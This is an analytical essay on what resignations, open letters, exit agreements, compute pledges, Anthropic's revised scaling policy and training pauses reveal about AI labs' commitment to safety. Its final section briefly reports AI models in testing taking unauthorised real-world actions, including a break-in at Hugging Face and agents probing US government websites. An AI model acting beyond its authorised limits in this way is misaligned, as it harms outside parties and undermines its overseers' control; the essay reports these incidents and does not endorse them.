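Employees who don't sign an open letter aren't necessarily opposed to it. Suppose 400 of a company's 1,000 employees are committed to safety, and 64 of them sign a letter along with 36 of the other employees. A signature raises the chance that someone is committed from 40% to 64%. Not signing lowers it only to about 37%, because 336 of the 400 committed employees didn't sign. If the chief executive's signature then persuaded another 36 uncommitted employees to sign, the letter would look more successful,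 but a signature would raise the chance only to 47%.

The number of signers matters in a different way when they threaten to act. A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's post thought that employees' letters work when they put pressure on managers, as the OpenAI staff's letter did in 2023, and doubted that this one would change US policy. OpenAI could hardly have continued if over 90% of its staff had left. The July 2026 signers didn't threaten to withhold anything. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, considered such letters very useful because they give officials cover for a wider range of actions. If so, the list can influence policy without showing what any signer would sacrifice.

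### Should safety researchers call for a halt in public?

Before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, people inside and outside the companies had argued about a much stronger statement. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Buteau and Bagiński wrote that many people who join AI companies to reduce the risk of human extinction think the race between companies is unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They argued that these people should say so publicly.

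The case for speaking out is that silence misleads the people who might act. One critic of the companies, commenting on the post, said that several elected officials had reacted to the lack of a clear plea from inside the labs. Politicians often hear that AI carries risks, but they seldom hear a researcher say that she takes part only because others are allowed to, and that she would like the government to stop everyone, including her own employer. An official can reasonably take this as a sign that insiders aren't very worried. The critic added that companies cite their safety research as a reason to let them continue, so a safety researcher who appears in public without mentioning her objections helps make the race look acceptable.

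The Google DeepMind researcher whose reasons for staying quiet came up earlier disagreed. He thought that a ban had little chance of being adopted, that governments would probably implement one badly, and that some plan short of a ban might still make AI safe. He worried about losing influence, partly because senior managers might come to regard all safety researchers as troublemakers. He recommended circulating an internal memo to change opinion inside a company. He asked critics to remember that people who keep quiet may simply disagree with them.

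If an employee said on a podcast that the world should stop, he expected her company to refuse her permission to give further interviews, and thought it might dismiss her only if she kept giving them against instructions. Communications departments often require the right to edit podcasts as well. He therefore advised listeners to assume that anyone who represents a large company in public isn't fully speaking their mind. On this account, moderate language in an interview could come from a researcher with moderate views or from an alarmed one who wants to be allowed to give another interview.

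The critic replied that if a company withdrew permission for such a remark, it would be using its researchers to reassure the public, and working there would be much harder to justify. The DeepMind researcher thought the critic was inferring too much from a press policy. He said that a large company consists of many groups with different aims, and that the people who approve interviews have little to do with those who decide how to train a model.

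They also disagreed about numbers. The DeepMind researcher said he would be shocked if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, would publicly ask for all AI companies to be shut down. The critic conceded that 50 might be hard to reach, but thought that even 12 respected people at one lab would make it easier for others to express the view. The 1,134 signatures of July 2026 don't show who was right, because the signers made a far weaker request.

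Others in the discussion gave examples of honest disagreement. One person who had worked at OpenAI said dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but thought the chance of it killing or disempowering people within a few decades was "tiny". They felt good about making OpenAI's models more capable and opposed a pause, though they would have supported a ban limited to dangerous forms of superintelligence. An outsider could not have told whether this person didn't call for a halt out of disagreement or timidity.

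Some employees have also been afraid to speak publicly. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind recalled a vague fear of doing so at both companies, more so at OpenAI, though there was often nothing specific they thought it reasonable to fear. Even during a period when they hardly cared whether they left OpenAI, they were afraid of making people angry enough to fire them. They had come to believe that trying to influence a company quietly achieves little in the long run and may strengthen the taboo against speaking out.

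An Anthropic employee who worked on making models more capable gave a different account. They considered the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless and were about 70% confident that a global moratorium lasting decades would be an improvement. They regularly said such things inside Anthropic and didn't find that it hurt them much socially, although they doubted this would be true at other labs. They stayed because they thought it valuable for Anthropic in particular to have more influence, and said they would probably quit if large numbers of people at rival companies felt as they did.

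If that employee's experience is typical, silence at Anthropic is better evidence of disagreement with a halt than silence at a company where speaking is riskier. Suppose 30 of 100 safety researchers at each of two labs want a halt, and 20 of them tell colleagues so at the tolerant lab but only three do at the intolerant one. At the tolerant lab, a silent researcher then has a 12.5% chance of wanting a halt (10 of 80), compared with 28% at the intolerant one (27 of 97). But the employee may not be typical, because people who suffer for speaking freely may leave and those who expect to suffer don't speak. Those who remain to describe speaking freely are therefore likely to have found it easy. The employee was also describing conversations inside the company, which outsiders can't hear and which don't alert policymakers.

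## What does it show when someone resigns or gives up money?

The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" kept their jobs and their shares. Someone who resigns over safety loses at least a salary, and often much more, because AI companies pay their staff partly in equity that employees own only after they have worked long enough for it to "vest". A resignation should be better evidence of commitment than a signature, but how much better depends on what the person stood to lose and what else they had to gain.

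### Three departures

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress. He came to think there was a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. According to a 2024 New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald, he told Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo said Altman claimed to agree but little changed. He resigned in April 2024.

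OpenAI asked Kokotajlo to sign exit papers with a non-disparagement clause, which would have stopped him from criticising the company. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #8*, Kokotajlo says it was clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused. He valued the equity at about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more, and he told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical.

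Kokotajlo never lost his equity. The news site Vox revealed the agreements in May, and on 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to drop the clause from its standard papers, as NBC Los Angeles reported. Kokotajlo confirmed that month that he still had his equity, according to the encyclopedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*.

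Kokotajlo risked the money but didn't give it up. His refusal is still good evidence about him, because he made it before he knew that OpenAI would back down. If he thought the company was 50% likely to carry out its threat, he accepted an expected loss of $850,000. A similar refusal today would show much less, because anyone who believes OpenAI's promise can decline to sign such a clause without fear of losing their vested equity.

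Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. He and Ilya Sutskever had led its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years. When he left, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike joined Anthropic.

What he gave up is much less clear. Neither NBC Los Angeles nor the NZ Herald gives a figure for his equity or mentions whether he signed the exit papers. But he published his criticism six days before OpenAI withdrew its threat, so if OpenAI had given him the same ultimatum as Kokotajlo, he may have risked a large sum.

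Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He resigned in September 2026, and *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that none of his equity there would have vested until he had worked there for six. He still had equity in OpenAI.

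Axios doesn't say how much the Anthropic equity was worth. Suppose a company grants an employee $2 million in shares over four years, and the first eighth vests after six months. If she resigns after four months, she gives up $250,000 that she could have received by waiting two more. She also gives up the other $1.75 million, but so does anyone who leaves at six months. The revealing part of Coxon's decision is therefore that he didn't wait. Leaving that early might cost less at OpenAI, which Nusca (2025) reported in a Fortune newsletter had ended a vesting restriction for new hires.

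### Two different charges

Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his criticism of each. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

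If he is right, better information about the danger might change decisions at OpenAI but not at Anthropic. Suppose a disaster would be 100 units bad and a launch is worth 5 units to the company. An engineer who thinks the launch has a 1% chance of causing disaster approves it, but would reject it if she learned the chance was 20%. An engineer at another lab already believes her company's launch has a 20% chance of causing disaster. But she thinks that if her company holds back, a careless rival will launch a similar model with a 30% chance of disaster, so she approves the launch too. Convincing her that both risks are twice as high would strengthen her case for going first, because the difference would grow from 10 percentage points to 20.

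Her approval reveals little about her commitment, as with the employees mentioned earlier who trusted their own company more than its rivals. She might have adopted the argument because it lets her keep a job she enjoys. An observer would learn more from what she did if the rival stopped.

Coxon had worked at both companies, so he can compare them better than most people can, though four months is a short time to get to know Anthropic. His account of OpenAI resembles that of the employee mentioned earlier, who thought most colleagues didn't take the danger of extinction seriously. But he also wrote that many executives and senior researchers sound "sensible" in the press and express fear privately, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. If some of those people work at OpenAI, his charge against Anthropic may apply to them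 too.

He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. His resignation is therefore evidence of how seriously he took that prospect, but not of any particular failure at Anthropic.

### Critics who stay

Two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly confirmed part of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), said staff did believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

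Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that employees' concern increased with their seniority. In his view, companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Together, they supported the claim that people at Anthropic understand the danger and continue anyway. But Hubinger's remark that the company is trying its best is hard to reconcile with Coxon's claim that it is acting irresponsibly. The remarks that Nolan quotes also don't support the charge against OpenAI's staff. Marks wrote that "AI developers" in general believe their technology could cause extinction, which, if anything, is evidence against that charge.

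Outsiders can learn more about the company from critics who stay than from critics who leave, who usually reveal more about themselves. Hubinger still sees the research as it happens, and he has no resignation to justify. He also admitted that there is no plan while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when a manager might be expected to sound reassuring. Outsiders therefore have good reason to believe him, whether or not he would sacrifice anything for safety.

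Hubinger's statement is weaker evidence of commitment than Coxon's departure, because he kept his job and may have risked little by speaking. In 2024 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that leaders of AI companies had long supported employees who voiced worries about AGI publicly, provided they didn't share confidential information. Mowshowitz doubted that this was the only limit. But if Achiam's description fits Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an employee who wasn't committed to safety could have written much the same statement.

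Coxon and Hubinger may see the danger in nearly the same way. Stanciuc thinks they disagree about whether fear of a worse competitor is a good enough reason to keep working.

### Other reasons to leave

A person's savings affect how much an observer can learn from their resignation. Kokotajlo put most of his wealth at risk, whereas Coxon gave up one company's equity and kept another's. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and presumably owned vested stock. Coxon's remaining equity also gives him a financial interest in OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic. But he also criticised OpenAI, which someone trying to raise its value would not do.

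Leike moved from OpenAI to a rival, Anthropic, which meant giving up less than a researcher who leaves the field. Researchers may also make such a move for better pay or a better team. Leike had led safety work at OpenAI, so his move suggests that he preferred to do that work at Anthropic, but it is little evidence of whether he would sacrifice a career for safety. Coxon's decision to leave the industry is better evidence of willingness to make that sacrifice, if he keeps to it.

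Leaving can also earn attention. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). TIME profiled Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, a research organisation. Its forecast *AI 2027* attracted about a million visitors in the first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours, and Rodriguez and Cox say the US vice-president read it. This attention doesn't prove that either man wanted fame, and Kokotajlo could hardly have predicted it when he refused to sign.

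The next person to resign can more easily predict that they will have a large audience. If that prospect attracts uncommitted people, a resignation will become weaker evidence of commitment, as the launch memos did when the reward for writing them rose.

Anger at an employer can look like concern for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the superalignment team, says he turned down nearly $1 million in equity that OpenAI offered him if he signed its exit papers. OpenAI had just fired him. Its main official reason was that he had leaked information, but he says it was because he had sent the board a memo about poor security. Turning down the money shows that he badly wanted to be free to speak, but someone who felt unfairly dismissed would want that even if they cared nothing about safety.

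A grievance and a safety concern can have the same cause. Aschenbrenner also says that OpenAI broke its promise to give the superalignment team computing power. If so, Leike had reason to be both frustrated as a manager and worried about the risks, and we can't tell from his criticism which mattered more to him.

### When agreements keep people quiet

Willison quotes Vox's finding that OpenAI's exit agreement banned criticism for life, and that even acknowledging the agreement violated it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. Only five had publicly said that OpenAI had released them. Outsiders had heard little from most people who left the company, and could easily have taken this to mean that those people had no serious complaints.

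Suppose 30 of 100 former employees have serious criticisms, and the other 70 would say nothing in any case. Suppose also that 15 of the critics would speak if no one had signed a non-disparagement clause, but only one would if everyone had.

| | Critics who speak | People who stay silent | Chance that a silent person is a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | 15 | 85 | about 18% |
| Everyone has signed one | 1 | 99 | about 29% |

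Without the clause, silence lowers the chance that someone is a critic from 30% to 18%. With it, silence lowers the chance only to 29%, because nearly all critics and contented people stay silent. If the clause is secret, an observer who doesn't know about it would wrongly estimate 18%.

OpenAI's reversal helped less than it might have. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release applied to a majority of past employees. One former employee commented on the LessWrong post that OpenAI had released them from the ban on criticism but apparently not from the ban on mentioning that ban. They said nothing in public until they had asked for and received permission. Altman said he had not known that OpenAI's contracts threatened people's equity, though Gizmodo reports that documents leaked to Vox showed he and other senior executives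 had signed papers containing such terms.

The post asked former employees who were free to speak to say so. The more of them who did, the more likely that those who stayed silent were still bound. The post expressed especial concern about people who now evaluated AI models or advised governments. One commenter replied that people in such jobs often avoid criticising companies anyway, so they don't seem partisan.

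Beth Barnes, then head of research at METR, which evaluates AI models, had signed the agreement when she left OpenAI. She said she had assumed it didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, and didn't recall the financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. She thought stronger pressures came from confidentiality obligations, many researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts, and companies' ability to punish critics informally, for example by collaborating with them less or making life harder for their colleagues. If she is right, silence would be more informative without non-disparagement clauses, but observers still couldn't treat it as approval.

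### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in an organisation that is getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Kokotajlo tried voice when he urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and chose exit when that seemed to have failed.

A resignation tells outsiders something, but it also removes a committed person from the group that could resist a bad decision. Suppose a lab's safety team has 30 members, 20 of them committed, and the lab's leaders would postpone a launch if at least 15 members refused to approve it. The 20 can force a delay. If six of them resign, the remaining 14 cannot, and each has less reason to stay. If another six leave, the public will have seen 12 resignations, but only eight committed members will remain to object to the next launch.

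Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. Kokotajlo told the magazine that the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up". That description fits people who no longer expected speaking up inside the company to work, though it is the opinion of someone who had also left.

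Employees' objections can carry more weight when they might leave. OpenAI's staff had great influence in November 2023 because they threatened to leave together, while a single resignation gives leaders much less reason to change course. Coxon acknowledged that his own resignation would not slow the race. But one departure can encourage other people to speak. According to the NZ Herald, the exits of Leike and Sutskever galvanised other former OpenAI employees, and Hubinger and Marks posted their remarks in response to Coxon.

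### Giving equity away

People can also give up money without resigning in protest. In September 2021 Barnes made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity she had. She said she could sell her shares only occasionally and that OpenAI didn't allow her to donate them directly. In 2023 she sold them all to avoid a real or apparent conflict of interest with her work at METR.

A binding pledge is good evidence of generosity, because it commits an employee to giving away money she could have kept. It doesn't show whether she would delay a launch. Suppose she has $10 million in shares and a delay would reduce their value by 10%. Without a pledge, she would lose $1 million. If she had pledged 80% of the shares, she would lose $200,000 and her chosen charities would lose $800,000.

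The pledge weakens her selfish reason to oppose the delay but may give her an unselfish one. If the charities work on preventing AI disasters, she could sincerely believe that a successful launch would do more for safety than a delay. For the same reason, someone committed to safety might sign a non-disparagement agreement to protect equity she intends to give away. If she supports the delay, she gives up less of her own money than a colleague who made no pledge, so her support is weaker evidence that she would accept a large personal loss.

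Selling the shares, as Barnes did, removes both reasons to protect their value. A seller who gets a fair price may sacrifice nothing, so selling is weaker evidence of generosity than a pledge is. But it gives others more reason to trust her judgement of whether a model is safe, because she no longer has shares that would lose value if she said it wasn't.

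## What do leaders' words, pledges and pauses reveal?

Someone who resigns over safety bears the loss personally, while a chief executive can promise safety at the company's expense and leave others to raise the money. Leaders also speak to investors, customers, regulators and staff at once, so they have more reasons than most employees to sound concerned, whether or not they would act on that concern when safety requires a sacrifice.

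### What companies say they value

The most systematic evidence about leaders' words comes from ordinary American companies. In *The Value of Corporate Culture*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) collected the values that S&P 500 companies listed on their websites in 2011. They sorted the 50 most common into nine groups. About 70% of the companies claimed a value from the group that included integrity, ethics and honesty.

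Companies that advertised integrity on their websites were no more profitable than others, faced no fewer class action lawsuits and had no higher market value relative to their assets (Tobin's q). Their customers were more satisfied, however, perhaps because companies write such statements with customers in mind. Guiso and colleagues suggest that many of these statements carry little information, because any company can easily post them.

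They then used anonymous surveys of about 410,000 full-time employees at 679 companies, which the Great Place to Work Institute carried out between 2007 and 2011. Employees rated from 1 to 5 how true it was that "management's actions match its words", and how true it was that management was honest and ethical.

Happy employees tend to praise everything about their employer, so Guiso and colleagues adjusted for employees' answers to a statement that should have little to do with integrity. When the statement was about whether the workplace was physically safe, a company that scored one standard deviation higher on matching words with actions had a Tobin's q 0.19 standard deviations higher. When it was about whether employees could be themselves at work, the difference was 0.47 standard deviations. The link with profitability was statistically significant only with the second adjustment.

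These are correlations, and a thriving company may find it easier to keep its word. The companies had also applied to be on a list of the best employers, so they weren't typical. But the employees' ratings contained information that the websites lacked. Guiso, Sapienza and their co-author reported in an earlier draft that the values companies advertised were uncorrelated with those their employees, and even their managers, shared.

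An AI company's employees have seen which promises their managers kept, so an outsider who wants to know whether its leaders mean what they say would learn more by asking the staff than by reading the company's website.

Employees of publicly traded companies rated their managers' integrity 0.21 standard deviations lower than employees of similar private companies did. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, but the finding doesn't show that going public will make their leaders less trustworthy. Only two companies in the sample had ratings from both before and after they went public, and the ratings fell sharply at one and rose slightly at the other.

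### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

A pledge with a number in it looks harder to make idly than a claim to value integrity. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the superalignment team, which Sutskever and Leike led, 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years. (Compute is the industry's word for computing power.)

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received anything close to 20%, according to half a dozen people who knew its work. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

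One of these people said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023. The promise could have meant 20 units in each of the four years, five units a year, or one or two units a year at first and the rest in the fourth year. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If that refers to the same 100 units, the team had received at most a tenth of what it was due under the first reading and less than half under the second, but was on schedule under the third.

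The words "to date" also meant that the promised compute would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more chips. If its total grew fivefold by 2027, the promised 20% of the original compute would be 4% of the new total.

The team's failed requests are stronger evidence than the percentages, because they don't depend on how one reads the pledge. Kahn's sources said that senior managers routinely refused to give the team extra chips between quarterly budgets, even though the team's share was far below 20% on any measure. These sources were anonymous and may have sympathised with the team, but they agreed on the main point.

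They disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then lost his influence in the company. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. The pledge may have depended on Sutskever's influence if the five are right. But if the team was always short of compute, OpenAI's leaders were reluctant to honour the pledge even while he had that influence.

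Indifference to safety doesn't fully explain what OpenAI did. A leadership that wanted only good publicity would have done better to promise 5% and deliver it. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, may also have changed their minds about which safety work was useful. After Leike resigned, they wrote that OpenAI needed to keep "elevating our safety work", and they emphasized testing the models it was developing. To tell a change of mind from a loss of interest, an observer would need to know whether the compute the team didn't get went to that testing or to new products.

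According to Tech Brew, Altman later said in the New Yorker that his "vibes" were out of step with much of traditional AI safety. That remark is easier to believe than a pledge, because it earns him no credit with people who worry about AI. It doesn't show whether he would delay a launch over a danger he did find convincing.

### Counting the safety staff

Staff numbers also indicate where a company's money goes. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. She called the investment in such jobs a "rounding error" compared with the money spent on making the systems more powerful.

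Salaries for safety staff are harder to fake than a slogan, and the company has to keep paying them. But the number of safety staff depends on who is counted. When OpenAI announced its superalignment team, it said that it expected many other teams to contribute, and that the new work was in addition to existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. Any company can respond to a low count in the same way. It can also raise the count without hiring anyone, by adding the word "safety" to more job titles.

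Headcount also leaves out the staff's resources, such as compute. OpenAI's superalignment team had about 25 people left when the company disbanded it. A team that size with a fifth of a company's compute could run far larger experiments than a hundred researchers with a hundredth of it.

Even a large, well-equipped safety team may never delay a launch. Suppose a lab earns $100 million a week from being ahead of its rivals, and its safety team costs $200 million a year in salaries and chips. Leaders who would willingly pay for the team might still refuse to wait three weeks for its results, because waiting would cost them $300 million. How often the team has delayed something is therefore better evidence than its size of how leaders treat conflicts between safety and speed. Changes in the safety team's share of staff at one company are also easier to interpret than differences between companies,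 which may define safety jobs differently. If a lab doubles in size and its safety team doesn't grow, that share has halved, however the lab defines safety jobs, as long as the definition hasn't changed.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which listed dangerous abilities its models might acquire and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise, under which the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's models outgrew its safeguards.

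Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of the policy. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. The company kept its existing protections, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. But it turned some stricter measures, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry.

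Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Second, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to put the later safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged the highest of RAND's security levels "currently not possible".

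Williams and Freund also argue, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Removing that penalty may make the company's admissions of danger more accurate.

Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It describes the goals as public targets that it will grade itself on, not hard commitments. Williams and Freund welcome the reports, but point out that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out, and that outsiders review the reports only in narrow circumstances. They also note that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and explains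 why it is launching anyway would cause less alarm than a pause.

Critics and defenders disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company is responsible for that impression. Williams and Freund found the warning in a footnote, which in the policy's first version covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards whenever a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

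A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding and that he should hold the company accountable. He argued that nobody has committed to pause if they can change the commitment at any time. He thought a pause would really depend on whether Anthropic's leaders considered it a good idea at the time. Another critic said that people had chosen their careers based on the promise. A defender replied that a completely new kind of policy was bound to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

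The employees in the first critic's account may have been sincere in what they said about the policy, but they couldn't stop the board from rewriting it. An outsider who relied on their word learned more about the employees than about the people in charge.

How much the change reveals about Anthropic's leaders depends on how many committed leadership teams would have done the same. Even committed leaders might drop the promise if they believed that a careless competitor would take the lead during a pause. Suppose 60% of committed teams and 90% of uncommitted ones would drop it under this pressure. Someone who had thought Anthropic's leaders 50% likely to be committed should lower that to 40%. They should lower their trust in the company's next promise by more than that, because both kinds of team would be likely to revise a burdensome promise.

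In July 2026 seven outside reviewers working for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause near dangerous thresholds. The reviewers accused the companies of "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. They still ranked Anthropic first of nine companies with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each got a C.

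Axios notes that several of the reviewers are well known for their fears about advanced AI, and that they relied largely on public documents. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's questions. Mistral, a French company that got a failing grade and didn't answer, objected that the method penalises developers who let customers adapt their models and add their own safety controls. That objection is to the grades and doesn't bear on whether four other companies changed their promises.

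When four companies retreat in the same direction, the retreat is stronger evidence about the pressure on all of them than about the leaders of any one. To compare the four, an observer has to look at how each one retreated, including whether it announced the change, explained it and offered something in return.

### The price of changing a promise

A promise may constrain its makers even if they can rewrite it. Suppose a company would lose 100 units by pausing, and that committed leaders would value averting the danger at 60, while uncommitted leaders would value it at 10. The company would lose 50 units' worth of trust if it broke the promise openly, but only 20 if it changed the policy in advance and explained the change.

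| Leadership | Pauses | Breaks the promise | Changes the policy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | −40 | −50 | −20 |
| Uncommitted | −90 | −50 | −20 |

Committed and uncommitted leaderships can both change the policy, and both do, so an observer can't tell them apart. If nobody could change it, an observer could tell them apart, because the committed leadership would pause and the uncommitted one would break its promise to pause.

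The pledge still binds the company, but only when a safeguard costs less than changing the policy. If the safeguard costs 15 and changing the policy costs 20, even leaders who place no value on the safeguard will install it.

Anthropic says that its safety policy pushed it to develop better filters, which it switched on in May 2025 at a reasonable cost, and that it rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where the required safeguards might be impossible. A committed company facing a real obstacle and an uncommitted one avoiding the expense would both have done this. Because Anthropic changed the policy before it had to meet the harder requirements, nobody found out whether it would have paused.

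A revocable policy can also bind employees who lack the power to change it. An engineer who wants to skip a required test can't rewrite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so she has to run the test or persuade someone senior to change the rule. Anthropic describes this as a "forcing function" that made the importance of safeguards clear to a growing organisation. The policy gives much less protection against the few people who can amend it.

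A company could make its safety commitments harder to weaken. It might agree that any weaker rule will apply only to models it starts training at least a year after the change, so that leaders can't loosen the policy to rescue a launch that is already in trouble. It might also require the consent of people who gain nothing from the launch. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has a limited rule of this sort. If the company goes ahead partly because competitors are creating similar risks anyway, its board and the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also have promised a minimum number of staff, or a minimum investment, for its safety goals. Such a promise would be a small burden for a company that meant to pursue the goals, and outsiders could check it.

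### Holding back a model, and an argument about praise

Before it made any of these promises, Anthropic kept a finished model off the market. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022, and later said it had chosen to use Claude for safety research before selling it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the lead with the public.

CSET discussed these decisions in its 2023 study of costly signals, in a case study on how companies release large language models. CSET treated both OpenAI's detailed report on the risks of GPT-4 and Anthropic's delay as costly signals of concern for safety. But it suggested that the launch of ChatGPT had pushed other companies to cut corners, and that Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid that kind of race.

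Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Altman had complained to her about the paper, which he thought criticised OpenAI and praised its rival. He told colleagues that the paper could harm OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended it as an academic analysis. Senior people at OpenAI discussed whether she should leave the board, and within weeks she and three other members voted to dismiss Altman.

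Altman's complaint reveals little about his own commitment to safety, because a chief executive might object to a director publicly praising a competitor during an investigation whether or not they cared about safety. The episode does suggest that AI companies' leaders expect such comparisons to matter to regulators. If so, they have a reason to make their companies look careful, and outsiders have some power to punish companies that don't look careful.

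Anthropic's decision to delay Claude in 2022 is limited evidence of a commitment to safety, because an uncommitted start-up might have done the same if it couldn't afford to serve millions of users or feared embarrassing mistakes. Still, the delay turned out to be expensive, and Anthropic was under little public pressure to hold back. But a company can stop exercising this kind of restraint. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than its competitors' models on most common tests, so the earlier delay did not reflect a lasting policy of staying behind the leaders.

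### Pausing before a share offering

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training after models they were testing took unauthorised actions in the real world, including the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic said at the end of the month that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

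An observer can judge such a decision by asking what a company would have done if it cared nothing about safety but feared lawsuits, regulation or a failed share offering. In this case, it had much to fear. Nolan reports that Anthropic filed confidentially in June for an offering that could value it at close to $2 trillion, and was aiming to list its shares as early as mid-October. OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of more than $1 trillion, though probably not until the following year. Both companies must describe their risks to investors.

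Suppose another break-in would reduce a $2 trillion valuation by just 1%, or $20 billion, and a pause makes a break-in five percentage points less likely. The pause then saves investors an expected $1 billion, so leaders who cared only about the share price would accept any pause that cost less than that. A pause of a few weeks after a widely known incident is therefore weak evidence of commitment at either company.

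OpenAI's next step also fits both interpretations. The company told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model at the time. About nine days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing towards AI that improves itself was risky, and that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for everyone. Like the executives who signed "Pacing the Frontier", he could sincerely want a joint slowdown while his company carried on without one.

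OpenAI appears to have sacrificed more with its decisions in late September. The Associated Press reported that it had again paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government websites, and would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

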